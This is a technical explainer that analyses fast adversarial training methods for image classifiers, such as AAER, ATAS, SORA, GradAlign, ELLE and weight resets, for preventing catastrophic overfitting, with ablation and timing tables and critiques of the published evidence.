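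For image G, the true class has a probability of 77% at the end of the step. The loss term pushes that class's logit down with a strength of 2.5 × 0.23, or 0.57, while the ordinary loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.23. If the step had raised the logit by 2, the logit term would push it back with a strength of 2 × 1.5 × 2, or 6, about ten times that of the loss term. At a probability of 99%, the loss term's strength would drop to 0.025. All these strengths are divided by m in the update.

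Lin and colleagues compare abnormal examples with normal ones, rather than penalizing all change in the logits, because some change is expected even in a robust network. The maximum in the formula makes the term zero once the logits of abnormal examples change no more than those of normal ones.

This reference level rises after a collapse, which would make the comparison too lenient. Lin and colleagues reply that the penalty acts before this happens, and in their RS-AAER run the normal examples remained a stable reference.

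Larger logit changes on normal examples also reduce V_A − V_N, so the update pushes toward them unless the code treats V_N as a constant. This unintended effect is small while abnormal examples are rare, because the push on each normal example is n/(m − n) times as strong as on an abnormal example with the same logit change. That ratio is one third in the invented batch, but less than 1% with one abnormal example in 128.

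### Which parts prevent the collapse

To find out what each part contributes, Lin and colleagues trained RS-AAER on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with every combination of the count n/m, the loss term and the logit term. They measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Parts of the penalty used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| Loss | 77.22% | 0.00% |
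| Logits | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Count and loss | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Loss and logits | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| Count and logits | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| Count, loss and logits | 64.56% | 23.87% |

Penalizing only the number of abnormal examples fails, as expected, because that number has no gradient. Training is then equivalent to plain RS-FGSM, which also ends at 0.00% at this budget.

With the logit term alone, accuracy under attack was 9.77%, which is hardly evidence of robustness, though Lin and colleagues say the term partly mitigates the collapse. A network that gave every image the same class would score 10% with or without an attack, and this one reached only 13.61% on clean images. The problem is probably that, without the factor n/m, one or two abnormal examples can dominate a batch. If λ₃ was the same in all the runs, a much smaller value might have worked better in this one.

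When the penalty includes the count, the logit term is enough to prevent the collapse. Adding the loss term raises robust accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.36 points that Lin and colleagues report for the full method over three runs. It raises clean accuracy by 7.91 points, so it mainly reduces how much the penalty lowers clean accuracy.

The network collapsed even when the penalty combined the count and the loss. This combination directly penalises the drop in loss that defines an abnormal example. At the usual setting for this budget, λ₂ is 7, so the update would push the loss at the end of the attack step up six times as strongly as ordinary training pushes it down. If training on abnormal examples were the sole cause of the collapse, reversing those updates should have prevented it.

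The success of the logit term is therefore weaker evidence for the vicious circle than it seems. Limiting how far the outputs can move along a gradient step may stabilise training whether or not abnormal examples drive the collapse. The ablation doesn't include a useful control, which would be to apply the same logit term to an equal number of randomly chosen normal examples.

### Why it costs so little

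AAER reuses losses and logits that the training step has already computed. On CIFAR-10, the network outputs ten logits per image, so comparing them takes negligible computation relative to a pass through the network.

Lin and colleagues timed one epoch with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on a single graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| RS-FGSM or N-FGSM | 11.0 |
| RS-AAER or N-AAER | 11.2 |
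| PGD-2 training | 16.4 |
| GradAlign | 36.1 |
| PGD-10 training | 59.1 |

The GradAlign training method penalises misaligned gradients, using the measure of the same name. This requires differentiating through a gradient, and so a double backward pass. AAER adds 0.2 seconds, or 1.8%, whereas the extra pair of passes in PGD-2 adds 5.4 seconds. A full backward pass through the network at x + η would probably have added several seconds, so the timing supports the view that AAER treats the outputs there as constants.

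In the separate implementation by Pan and Yao, N-AAER trained slightly faster than N-FGSM, taking 1,864 seconds for 100 epochs instead of 1,941. N-AAER does everything N-FGSM does and also computes the penalty, so the difference must come from variation in timing or details of the code. The penalty adds too little time to show up in these measurements. Both methods used 1.39 GB of memory. GAT and NuAT, two single-step methods that penalise differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, needed 1.90 GB and about 2,900 seconds.

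### Choosing the three weights

Only two of the three weights need tuning. λ₁ multiplies the whole penalty, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling both λ₂ and λ₃. Lin and colleagues keep λ₁ at 1 throughout their main experiments.

They tested the sensitivity to each weight on CIFAR-10 at 16/255:

- With a small λ₁, training collapses. Raising it from 1 to 2 leaves robust accuracy unchanged but reduces clean accuracy.
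- Raising λ₂ from a small value improves both accuracies, but between 7 and 14 robust accuracy levels off and clean accuracy falls.
- At a λ₃ of 2.25, training collapses. Larger values prevent this but reduce clean accuracy. The chosen value is 3.25.

Making the penalty too weak is riskier than making it too strong. Too strong a penalty reduces clean accuracy, but lowering λ₃ by less than a third from its chosen value destroys the network's robustness.

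The best weights also change with the budget. For RS-AAER on CIFAR-10, λ₂ rises from 2.5 at 8/255 to 5.0 at 12/255 and 7.0 at 16/255, then falls to 5.75 at 32/255. Over the same budgets, λ₃ rises from 1.5 to 2.75 and 3.25, then returns to 1.5. N-AAER needs a much smaller λ₃, only 0.15 at 8/255, probably because its stronger noise already has much of the same effect.

The next table gives λ₂ and λ₃ at 8/255 for different datasets and networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100 are smaller versions of ImageNet. WideResNet-34 is larger than PreActResNet-18.

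| Dataset | Network | RS-AAER: λ₂, λ₃ | N-AAER: λ₂, λ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 2.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34 | 4.0, 2.0 | 2.5, 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34 | 2.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | 0.6, 0.85 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PreActResNet-18 | 0.75, 0.15 | 0.25, 0.05 |
| ImageNet-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 3.0, 2.5 | 1.25, 0.25 |

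These values follow no obvious rule. Moving to the larger network raises both weights of RS-AAER on CIFAR-10 but lowers them on CIFAR-100. The λ₃ of RS-AAER differs by a factor of nearly 17 between Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100.

The effect of the loss term also depends on λ₂. When λ₂ is below 1, as it is for both versions on Tiny-ImageNet, training still lowers the loss at the end of an abnormal step, but more weakly than usual. On CIFAR-10, training raises that loss.

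When Lin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of the usual 30, they increased the strength of the penalty gradually from zero to its full value over the first 20 epochs. They also tried AAER with multi-step adversarial training, but couldn't find weights that improved robustness.

Searching for weights can use up the time that single-step training saves. At 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, one AAER run takes about 336 seconds and one PGD-10 run about 1,773 seconds, so five trial runs of AAER take nearly as long as one run of the multi-step method. Teymourian and colleagues object to such tuning in fast adversarial training generally, because it undermines the goal of achieving robustness with little computation. In their comparison, they keep λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ at 1, 1.5 and 0.15 on all datasets and networks, the values Lin and colleagues chose for N-AAER on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This tests how well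 the method transfers without tuning, but not how well it could perform if tuned for each dataset.

### Penalising every example instead

AAER penalises large changes in output only on abnormal examples, whereas two older methods penalise such changes on every example. TRADES measures the change in the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The other method, introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, penalises the distance between the logits of each clean image and those of its perturbed copy.

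Both methods normally use multi-step attacks. Lin and colleagues reduced the attack to a single step, combined each method with the noise and step size of RS-FGSM or N-FGSM, and tried two penalty weights for each combination. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
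| with TRADES, weight 1 | 35.56% | 0.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| with logit pairing, weight 1 | 46.59% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RS-AAER | 46.14% | 32.17% | 23.87% | 10.62% |
| N-FGSM | 47.91% | 36.23% | 27.14% | 8.30% |
| with TRADES, weight 1 | 41.24% | 16.40% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| with TRADES, weight 6 | 49.56% | 35.98% | 26.13% | 0.24% |
| with logit pairing, weight 0.5 | 46.03% | 27.85% | 0.32% | 0.00% |
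| with logit pairing, weight 1 | 48.32% | 33.36% | 23.46% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 48.31% | 36.52% | 28.20% | 12.97% |

With the weaker noise of RS-FGSM, neither method prevented the collapse at 12/255 or above. Their clean accuracy at 12/255 and 16/255 was 90% to 93%, compared with 74.40% and 64.56% for RS-AAER. High clean accuracy is typical once the training attack becomes harmless.

A penalty on the difference between two outputs has the same weakness as a single-step attack, because it can be close to zero even when the prediction changes partway along the step and then changes back. AAER has this weakness too, since it treats an example as normal if the loss peaks and then falls back exactly to its starting value.

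The results are less clear with the stronger noise of N-FGSM. TRADES with a weight of 6 had higher robust accuracy than N-AAER at 8/255, and at 16/255 it was about two points lower but didn't collapse. Raising the weight of logit pairing from 0.5 to 1 increased its robust accuracy at 16/255 from 0.32% to 23.46%. An even larger weight might also have prevented the collapse at 32/255. Lin and colleagues tuned λ₂ and λ₃ separately for each budget but tried only two weights for the older methods. The comparison therefore shows that one-step TRADES and logit pairing aren't reliable at those weights, but it doesn't prove that AAER works because it singles out abnormal examples.

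### Where the comparison begins

TRADES and logit pairing compare the perturbed image with the clean one, while AAER starts from the noisy image x + η. Pan objects to penalties that start from the noisy image because a network can reduce them by flattening its outputs in the direction of the attack's gradient. This weakens the training attack without making the network robust. Pan calls this a masking feedback loop and reports that in experiments it destroyed the robust region of the weights.

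If the objection is right, it should apply to AAER as well, though this is an inference, because Pan doesn't test AAER with different starting points. AAER's design also limits the effect. The logit term applies only to abnormal examples and stops once their outputs change no more than those of normal ones, so the method doesn't reward flattening the outputs further.

Pan's own figures barely support the objection. The only listed run with a penalty measured from the attack's starting point scored 49.85% against AutoAttack, almost the same as two comparable runs at 49.92% and 49.93%. Three other runs without the clean image collapsed to between 5% and 8%, but they used a stronger penalty, which could be why.

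Pan also argues for using the clean image because it doesn't depend on the network's current weights. The random noise η doesn't either, so this argument can't distinguish the two starting points. The remaining difference is that the clean image is a real photograph with a known label, while the noisy one lies slightly outside the data.

Starting from the clean image does not always prevent gradient masking. Pan's method starts there, and without an additional safeguard it collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem with logit pairing. Plots showed that a network trained that way had a bumpier loss surface than comparison networks, with small gradients around the starting point, which can be a form of gradient masking.

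Lin and colleagues also trained a version of AAER without noise, starting the attack from the clean image. At 8/255 it reached 46.66% accuracy against 50-step PGD, compared with 46.14% for RS-AAER and 0.00% for plain FGSM. At 16/255 it reached 24.12%, compared with 23.87% for RS-AAER. Its clean accuracy was lower than RS-AAER's at both budgets. Because the two AAER versions differ in noise, step size and λ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, but it shows no sign that starting from the noisy image harms robustness.

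Masking should also cause an unusually large drop in accuracy between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, but at 8/255 N-AAER loses 3.5 points, about the same as the 3.7 points lost by a network trained with PGD-10. Moving the comparison to the clean image would add a forward pass, though. Pan's method makes that extra pass and takes 1.05 hours per run, while the strongest single-step methods without it take 0.7 to 0.8 hours.

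## Preventing the overshoot by changing the attack, the loss surface or the weights

AAER penalises abnormal examples once they appear. Other remedies can act earlier, on the conditions that produce an overshoot. In the quadratic model, when the loss bends downwards, a gradient step lowers it if the step is longer than 2‖g‖₁/|pᵀHp|, twice the distance to the peak. A training method can therefore shorten the step or train the network to have less curvature relative to its gradient. It can also restore earlier weights after an overshoot has done damage. The right step length changes during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that a single step at first raises the loss about as much as several small ones do, but not later on.

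### Testing shorter steps along the same line

Kim and colleagues use the network's predictions to decide how far to move each image. For every batch, their method does the following:

1. Add uniform noise η between −ε and +ε, compute the gradient at x + η, and take a step δ of 1.25ε along its sign. The total change is Δ = η + δ.
2. Run the network on c evenly spaced points between the clean image x and x + Δ.
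3. Train on the first of these points that the network misclassifies, or on x + Δ if it classifies them all correctly. If the network already misclassified the noisy image x + η, train on the clean image instead.

The method thus trains on x + k\*Δ, where

$$k^* = \min\{k \in \{1/c,\, 2/c,\, \dots,\, 1\} : f(x + k\Delta) \ne y\}$$

and f here stands for the predicted class. With c = 4, a network that is wrong at the halfway point and right at both ends trains on the halfway point. Plain single-step training would never visit it.

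Early in a run the network misclassifies most images, so it trains mainly on clean images, and the average perturbation grows as the network improves. To test whether this gradual increase alone prevents collapse, Kim and colleagues used each epoch's average perturbation as the budget for every image in RS-FGSM training. Training still collapsed, so choosing a perturbation length for each image matters.

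But the rule is based on predictions, and an example can be abnormal without a wrong prediction. In that case the method trains on the full step, which is the abnormal example. Kim and colleagues started with a different rule, which picks the k between 0 and 1 with the highest loss. Without noise, that rule would exclude abnormal examples because the starting point is one of the candidates. It would also need no more forward passes than the rule they adopted.

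The model can also misclassify a range of points between two tested ones. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports that the method collapsed on CIFAR-100 despite the checks.

The method takes c + 4 forward or backward passes per update, compared with 4 for RS-FGSM and 6 for two-step PGD training. The checks use fewer resources than this count suggests, because the network doesn't have to store intermediate results for a backward pass. In the original paper's timings, 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 3.2 hours with RS-FGSM, 3.5 to 4.4 hours with the new method for c between 2 and 4, and 4.5 hours with two-step PGD. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports less favourable timings of 0.61 hours for the method and 0.22 for RS-FGSM, a ratio of 2.8.

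### Shorter steps where gradients are large

That paper's own method, ATAS (Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step size), avoids the checks by setting each image's step from the size of its gradient. It keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length for every training image, updated once per epoch:

$$v \leftarrow \beta v + (1-\beta)\,\|g\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v}}$$

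Here c is a small constant that limits the step, not a number of test points. On CIFAR-10, β is 0.5, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255, so an image with almost no gradient gets a step of nearly 16/255. The step falls to 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and to 4/255 when √v is 0.03.

A short step from a random start cannot reach much of the allowed perturbation range. ATAS starts from the perturbation it found for the same image in the previous epoch, so short steps can add up over several epochs. This requires storing one perturbation per training image. For ImageNet, ATAS stores them at 32 × 32 pixels instead of 224 × 224, which cuts the number of values by a factor of 49. ATAS needs no extra passes. Training a ResNet-18 took 0.30 hours with ATAS and 0.22 hours with RS-FGSM, and training times were about equal on a larger network.

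A weaker attack does not fully explain why ATAS works. In a separate test, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* combined the adaptive step with an ordinary random start on a large network. Training did not collapse, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 it replaced.

The size of the gradient is still an indirect guide to overshooting. At equal curvature, a larger gradient would allow a longer step, yet ATAS shortens it. Shortening the step is right only if curvature grows faster than the gradient across images. The loss peaks inside the budget on large-gradient images, which suggests that it does. If curvature grew with the square of the gradient, the distance to the peak would be inversely proportional to the gradient, which is close to the rule ATAS uses. The rule would fail on an image with a small gradient and strong downward curvature,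 because ATAS would give it one of the longest steps.

### Estimating where the loss peaks

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the distance to the peak from the slopes at the two ends of the step. Their ratio is

$$r = \frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

The ratio r equals 1 if the loss is a straight line, 0 if the step ends at the peak, and less than 0 if the step has passed it. In the quadratic model, if a step of length α has ratio r, the peak is at a distance of α/(1 − r) from the start of the step.

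SORA turns this into a step-size rule with three changes. It replaces r with a running average v, in which the newest batch has a weight of 0.05. It fixes the numerator at 0.02, or 5.1/255, for stability. And it caps the result at twice the budget:

$$\alpha^* = \begin{cases}\min\left(2\epsilon,\; \dfrac{0.02}{1-v}\right) & v < 1\\[2mm] 2\epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SORA's attack starts from uniform noise between −ε and +ε. It then moves each pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign by a separate random distance between 0 and α\*, averaging α\*/2. SORA keeps pixel values within the valid range but doesn't clip the total change to the budget.

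The slope at the end of a step is known only after the network has processed the perturbed images. Using it on the same batch would require another attack. Because the weights change little between updates, SORA can apply the estimate to the next batch instead. Like PertAlign, SORA adds almost no computation.

Suppose every image had the loss curve of the worked example, with its peak at 2.55/255. The estimate would settle at 5.1/255, giving an average step of 2.55/255, which happens to land exactly on the peak. If we ignore the variation between pixels, the fixed numerator makes the average step settle at √(0.01d), where d is the distance to the peak. For a peak at 1/255, the average step is 1.6/255, which passes the peak but still ends above the starting loss. The average step would lower the loss only if the peak were closer than about 0.64/255. With SORA, the loss therefore has to curve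 a lot before a typical example becomes abnormal.

It does not adjust for an unusual image, because all images in a batch share the same α\*. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by arguing that a collapse affects the whole dataset at once. But when Pan followed a collapse image by image, some images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. A shared step can overshoot on these images while the average slope still looks normal.

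The estimate hardly matters on CIFAR-10. α\* is at its cap of 16/255 whenever v is above about 0.68, and it stays there after a few early batches, so a shorter step isn't what prevents the collapse on this dataset. On PathMNIST, the bowel-tissue dataset, α\* changes throughout training, and removing the estimate cut accuracy against PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random distances instead left it at 45.35%.

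### Moving some pixels less than others

Golgooni and colleagues proposed ZeroGrad in 2021. It leaves pixel values with tiny gradients unchanged, because moving them risks an overshoot for almost no expected gain. Its companion method, MultiGrad, computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixel values whose gradients all have the same sign. Both methods make an overshoot less likely by changing the direction of the step. However, ZeroGrad needs a threshold, and Teymourian and colleagues point out that the right one depends on the dataset, the network and the stage of training. MultiGrad depends less on tuning but needs more computation and memory.

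A gradual version of the same idea comes from Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. They replace the sign step with

$$\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

In this formula, p sets how the attack measures perturbation size and is not the sign vector. As p goes to infinity, q approaches 1 and the formula becomes FGSM. At p = 2, each pixel value moves in proportion to its gradient. For values of p in between, pixel values with larger gradients move more.

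Lowering p also shortens the whole step. If all 3,072 gradients of a CIFAR-10 image had the same size, a budget of 8/255 would move each value by 6.2/255 at p = 32, 4.8/255 at p = 16 and only 0.14/255 at p = 2. This explains the trade-off that Mehouachi and Jabari found with a fixed p, where low values prevented the collapse but gave less robustness, and high values eventually led to a collapse. The highest p that avoided collapse was between 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10 and below 16 on CIFAR-100.

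They therefore choose p separately for each image, according to how concentrated its gradient is. Their measure is adapted from the participation ratio in quantum mechanics:

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

It is roughly the number of pixel values that matter to the gradient. For four gradients of equal size it is 4, for a single non-zero gradient it is 1, and for gradients of 10, 1, 1 and 1 it is 1.6. With d pixel values, PR₁ also gives the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector, since cos θ = √(PR₁/d). In terms of this angle, the rule for choosing q is

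$$q = 1 + \frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta} - 1\right)$$

β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, is the fraction by which the rule is meant to reduce the angle. The entropy gap, ΔH, is a second measure of unevenness. It is the unweighted average of −log ρᵢ minus the average weighted by ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is pixel value i's share of the total absolute gradient.

When the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, θ is about 37 degrees and ΔH is about 0.69. The rule then gives p ≈ 73 for β = 0.02 and p ≈ 16 for β = 0.1. Mehouachi and Jabari saw both PR₁ and ΔH drop sharply at the onset of a collapse, and each drop raises q and so lowers p. Training with this rule takes 2% longer than with plain FGSM.

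Their theory does not explain how this prevents abnormal examples, because it assumes that the loss is convex (never bends downwards) near each image, in which case every step along the gradient's sign raises the loss. The convergence proof for ATAS makes the opposite assumption, that the loss is concave in the pixels, and only a linear loss satisfies both. The adaptive norm may still reduce overshooting simply because its steps are shorter and move the low-gradient pixels least.

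### Why noise helps

As de Jorge and colleagues observed, clipping shrinks the effective gradient step of RS-FGSM. The nominal step of 1.25ε moves a pixel value by only 0.86ε on average. The root mean square of the total change is 0.89ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. At first sight, then, noise seems to help by making perturbations smaller.

N-FGSM is a counterexample to this explanation. It uses stronger noise and no clipping, so its typical total change is 1.53ε, yet it is more stable than RS-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues attribute its success, like that of other random starts, to the variety of starting points. Doubling the range of the noise multiplies the volume of possible starting points by 2³⁰⁷².

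But the noise in N-FGSM doesn't make the attack test a range of distances between the clean image and its FGSM example. The step always moves every pixel value of the noisy image by exactly ε. The noise also barely changes the starting position along any fixed direction, because the 3,072 random changes mostly cancel, typically leaving a shift of about 2% of ε per pixel value.

Noise changes the point at which training computes the gradient, and so the direction of the step. This makes little difference where the loss is almost linear, but a single step works there anyway. Where the loss is strongly curved, different noise leads to different directions, and a dip in the loss at the end of one step does little to lower the loss at the end of another. On this reading, noise varies the direction mainly once the loss surface has begun to curve strongly. The same variation would also disturb a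 label pattern in the perturbation, which is the effect LIET aims for with its class patterns.

Mehouachi and Jabari prove that adding uniform noise to a gradient probably raises PR₁, and so brings the gradient closer to its sign vector, provided the noise swamps enough of the small entries. Noise weaker than every entry lowers PR₁ on average. This would fit with strong noise working better than weak noise. But the lemma is more an analogy than an explanation, because it adds independent noise to the gradient itself, whereas N-FGSM adds noise to the pixels, which changes the gradient only through the curvature of the loss.

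### Straightening the loss surface

The remedies so far mostly accept the loss surface and adapt the attack to it. Two penalties instead train the network to have a straighter surface, so that a long step remains reliable. GradAlign, in the form that Teymourian and colleagues give, adds

$$\lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

to the training loss, with η uniform between −ε and +ε and λ = 0.2. If the two gradients point the same way, the penalty is zero. If they are perpendicular, it is 0.2.

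GradAlign is slow because this penalty requires double backpropagation. Kim and colleagues measured 13.6 hours for a GradAlign run, compared with 3.2 hours for RS-FGSM. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports 182.7 hours against 43.5, and a ResNet-50 did not fit in the memory of the GPUs used there.

ELLE, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures the bend from losses alone. It draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget around the image and picks a random point x_c on the line between them, a fraction a of the way from x_a to x_b. The penalty is

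$$\lambda\,\big|\ell(x_c) - (1-a)\,\ell(x_a) - a\,\ell(x_b)\big|^2$$

If the loss is linear between the two points, its value at x_c equals the weighted average of the losses at the ends, and the penalty is zero. If the losses at the ends are 0.4 and 0.8 and the loss halfway is 0.9, the deviation from the average is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. ELLE needs three extra forward passes and ordinary backpropagation through them, but no double backpropagation. Teymourian and colleagues used λ = 1000 and warn that too large a value can cause numerical overflow in the weights.

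For a quadratic loss, the deviation is a(1 − a)/2 times |uᵀHu|, where u = x_b − x_a. This is the curvature term from the overshoot formula, measured along a random line instead of the attack direction. If all the curvature lay along one attack direction, the term for a random line would average about 1/4,600 of its value for a full FGSM step. GradAlign would have the same difficulty because it also compares gradients in a random direction.

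Both penalties can still work because the curvature of real loss surfaces isn't confined to one direction. The attack direction differs between images and changes with the noise, and in the collapse that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the surface became strongly curved in random directions too. A network with no curvature anywhere in the budget would have no abnormal examples. At a finite λ, however, training leaves some curvature because this allows a lower training loss, and the remaining curvature may be concentrated in the attack direction.

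The penalties also restrict more than they need to. ELLE squares the deviation, so it penalises upward bends as much as downward ones, although only downward bends cause overshooting. Teymourian and colleagues similarly object that GradAlign constrains the network and lowers clean accuracy by aligning gradients in directions that no attack takes.

### Returning to the average weights

When training has gone wrong, Pan goes back to weights from before the damage and leaves the step and the loss surface unchanged. The training protocol already keeps a running average w̄ of the weights and measures the accuracy of the current weights against PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If that accuracy is more than eight percentage points below its best value so far, the method replaces the current weights with w̄ and continues training.

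The threshold is based on the gap between the accuracy drops seen in healthy training and those seen in collapses. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The method also limits resets to five per run and requires three epochs between them. Without the three-epoch wait, it would often reset again immediately, because the average weights score below the earlier peak.

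Timing is critical. In one run, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run failed. The averaging formula makes this plausible:

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w + 0.0005\,w$$

A collapse that takes 75 updates replaces less than 4% of the weight average. With batches of 128 images, a full epoch replaces about 17% and two epochs 32%. The average therefore lags behind the weights. It is still robust just after a collapse, but the collapsed weights soon contaminate it.

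Pan argues instead that random movements cancel in an average while the current weights wander further. These two claims don't fit together well, because although movements around a fixed point do cancel, the average of weights that wander without limit eventually wanders too. The delay alone is enough to explain a successful reset. As a control, a reset at a fixed epoch rescued the same training run, so the benefit comes from the older weights and not from the detection.

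#### The training method underneath

The reset needs a training method whose average weights stay robust. Pan builds one with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

CE is the cross-entropy with softened labels, and z_c and z_a are the logits for the clean and the perturbed image. Z_c and Z_a are the matrices of these logits for a batch of B images, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. On CIFAR-10, γ rises to 4.0 during training and m to 2.5. Each update takes three forward passes, one each for the noisy starting point, the clean image and the perturbed image.

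The last term resembles the logit term of AAER, but it applies to every image and measures the change from the clean image. It discourages any large change in the outputs, whether the attack raises the loss or lowers it. This part of the method can make deep overshoots rarer but can't rule them out, since half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset.

#### Why plain FGSM training can't be rescued

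When Pan added the reset to plain FGSM training, it did no better than selecting the best average weights from an ordinary run. With no limit, the reset triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to the persistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM training.

The attack is a likely source of that bias. A reset restores weights with a straighter loss surface but doesn't change the fixed-length step or the training loss, so the step can overshoot again for the same reason. Each new collapse adds more damaged weights to the average, so the next reset starts from worse weights.

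Pan also tried a gentler version that continuously pulls the weights towards their average. It failed in one of five runs. In that run, the network degraded slowly, and the two sets of predictions that the trigger compared never diverged enough to activate it. A stronger pull ruined training because it also held back the weight changes needed for learning.

### Prevention or repair

None of these remedies checks whether the attack step lowered the loss, so none rules out abnormal examples completely. They differ in how directly they act on the overshoot.

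| Remedy | Extra computation | When an abnormal example can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Testing shorter steps | c forward passes | the prediction stays correct at every tested point |
| ATAS | none, but stores perturbations | a small gradient hides strong curvature |
| SORA | almost none | an image is much more curved than the batch average |
| Adaptive norm | about 2% | the shortened step still passes the peak |
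| Strong noise | none | the surface folds in many directions |
| GradAlign | double backpropagation | curvature remains along the attack direction |
| ELLE | three forward passes | curvature remains along the attack direction |
| Weight reset | no extra passes, but a three-pass base method | at any time before or after a reset |

SORA comes closest to prevention by design, because it responds to the slope reversal that comes before a fall in loss. GradAlign and ELLE would remove the cause if they could reduce their penalties to zero. ATAS and the adaptive norm depend on the gradient being a good proxy for curvature. Testing shorter steps replaces many harmful examples with useful ones but misses the harmful ones that never change the prediction. The weight reset only limits the damage, because the network may have trained on abnormal examples for most of an epoch before the reset happens.

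This ranking is based on how the methods work, because direct measurements are missing. Kim and colleagues report that distortion stayed at zero throughout training with their method, but that measure counts only wrong predictions. Teymourian and colleagues say that SORA avoids abnormal examples and illustrate this with a drawing, but their main plot of the share of abnormal examples comes from plain FGSM training. The main texts of the ATAS and adaptive-norm papers don't give counts of abnormal examples under their remedies, and neither does Pan.

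A useful count of abnormal examples would use both each method's own training step and a common step of 8/255. A method that takes shorter steps will produce fewer abnormal examples even on an unchanged loss surface, so a count with its own step can't show whether the network has become less distorted. Adding the count with the common step would distinguish a safer attack from a straighter loss surface.

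## How the methods compare in tests

Published tests of these methods differ in the perturbation budget, the weights tested and the amount of tuning allowed, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing those conditions. N-AAER is slightly ahead of N-FGSM in one set of tests, behind it in another and level with it in a third.

### The original results for AAER

Lin and colleagues made their main comparison in 2023, before LIET, SORA and Pan's weight resets existed. They trained a PreActResNet-18 three times with each method, for 30 epochs each time. They tested the final weights rather than an earlier checkpoint, so a network that collapsed and didn't recover scored close to zero.

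In the CIFAR-10 scores given earlier, the benefit of the penalty depended heavily on the base method. Against 50-step PGD at 16/255, the penalty added nearly 24 percentage points to the score of RS-FGSM, which collapsed without it, but only about one point to that of N-FGSM, which didn't collapse. N-AAER scored 28.20%, close to the 29.34% of ten-step PGD training.

In other settings, too, AAER helps more when the base method collapses. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where neither base method collapses, it adds only 0.13 points to RS-FGSM and 0.40 to N-FGSM. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, RS-FGSM averaged 10.58% with a standard deviation of 13.10 points, so some runs must have failed, while RS-AAER was stable at 25.31%. N-FGSM was also stable there, and AAER raised it only from 26.29% to 26.81%. At 32/255 on CIFAR-100, N-FGSM collapsed too, while N-AAER still scored 5.45%.

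The penalty added between 0.2 and 1.4 points wherever N-FGSM was stable, across five datasets and two networks. Some of these gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-100, N-FGSM scored 20.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.74 points, and N-AAER scored 20.90%. Tuning alone could produce a small gain, because N-FGSM is N-AAER with all penalty weights at zero, so a search that includes small weights is unlikely to end far below N-FGSM. Stronger noise also helped more than the penalty did, since N-FGSM beat RS-AAER at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 on both CIFAR datasets.

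AutoAttack lowers all the scores but barely changes the methods' ranking. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, N-AAER falls to 20.18%, N-FGSM to 19.06% and PGD training to 22.29%. At 8/255, N-AAER scores 44.79% and N-FGSM 44.43%.

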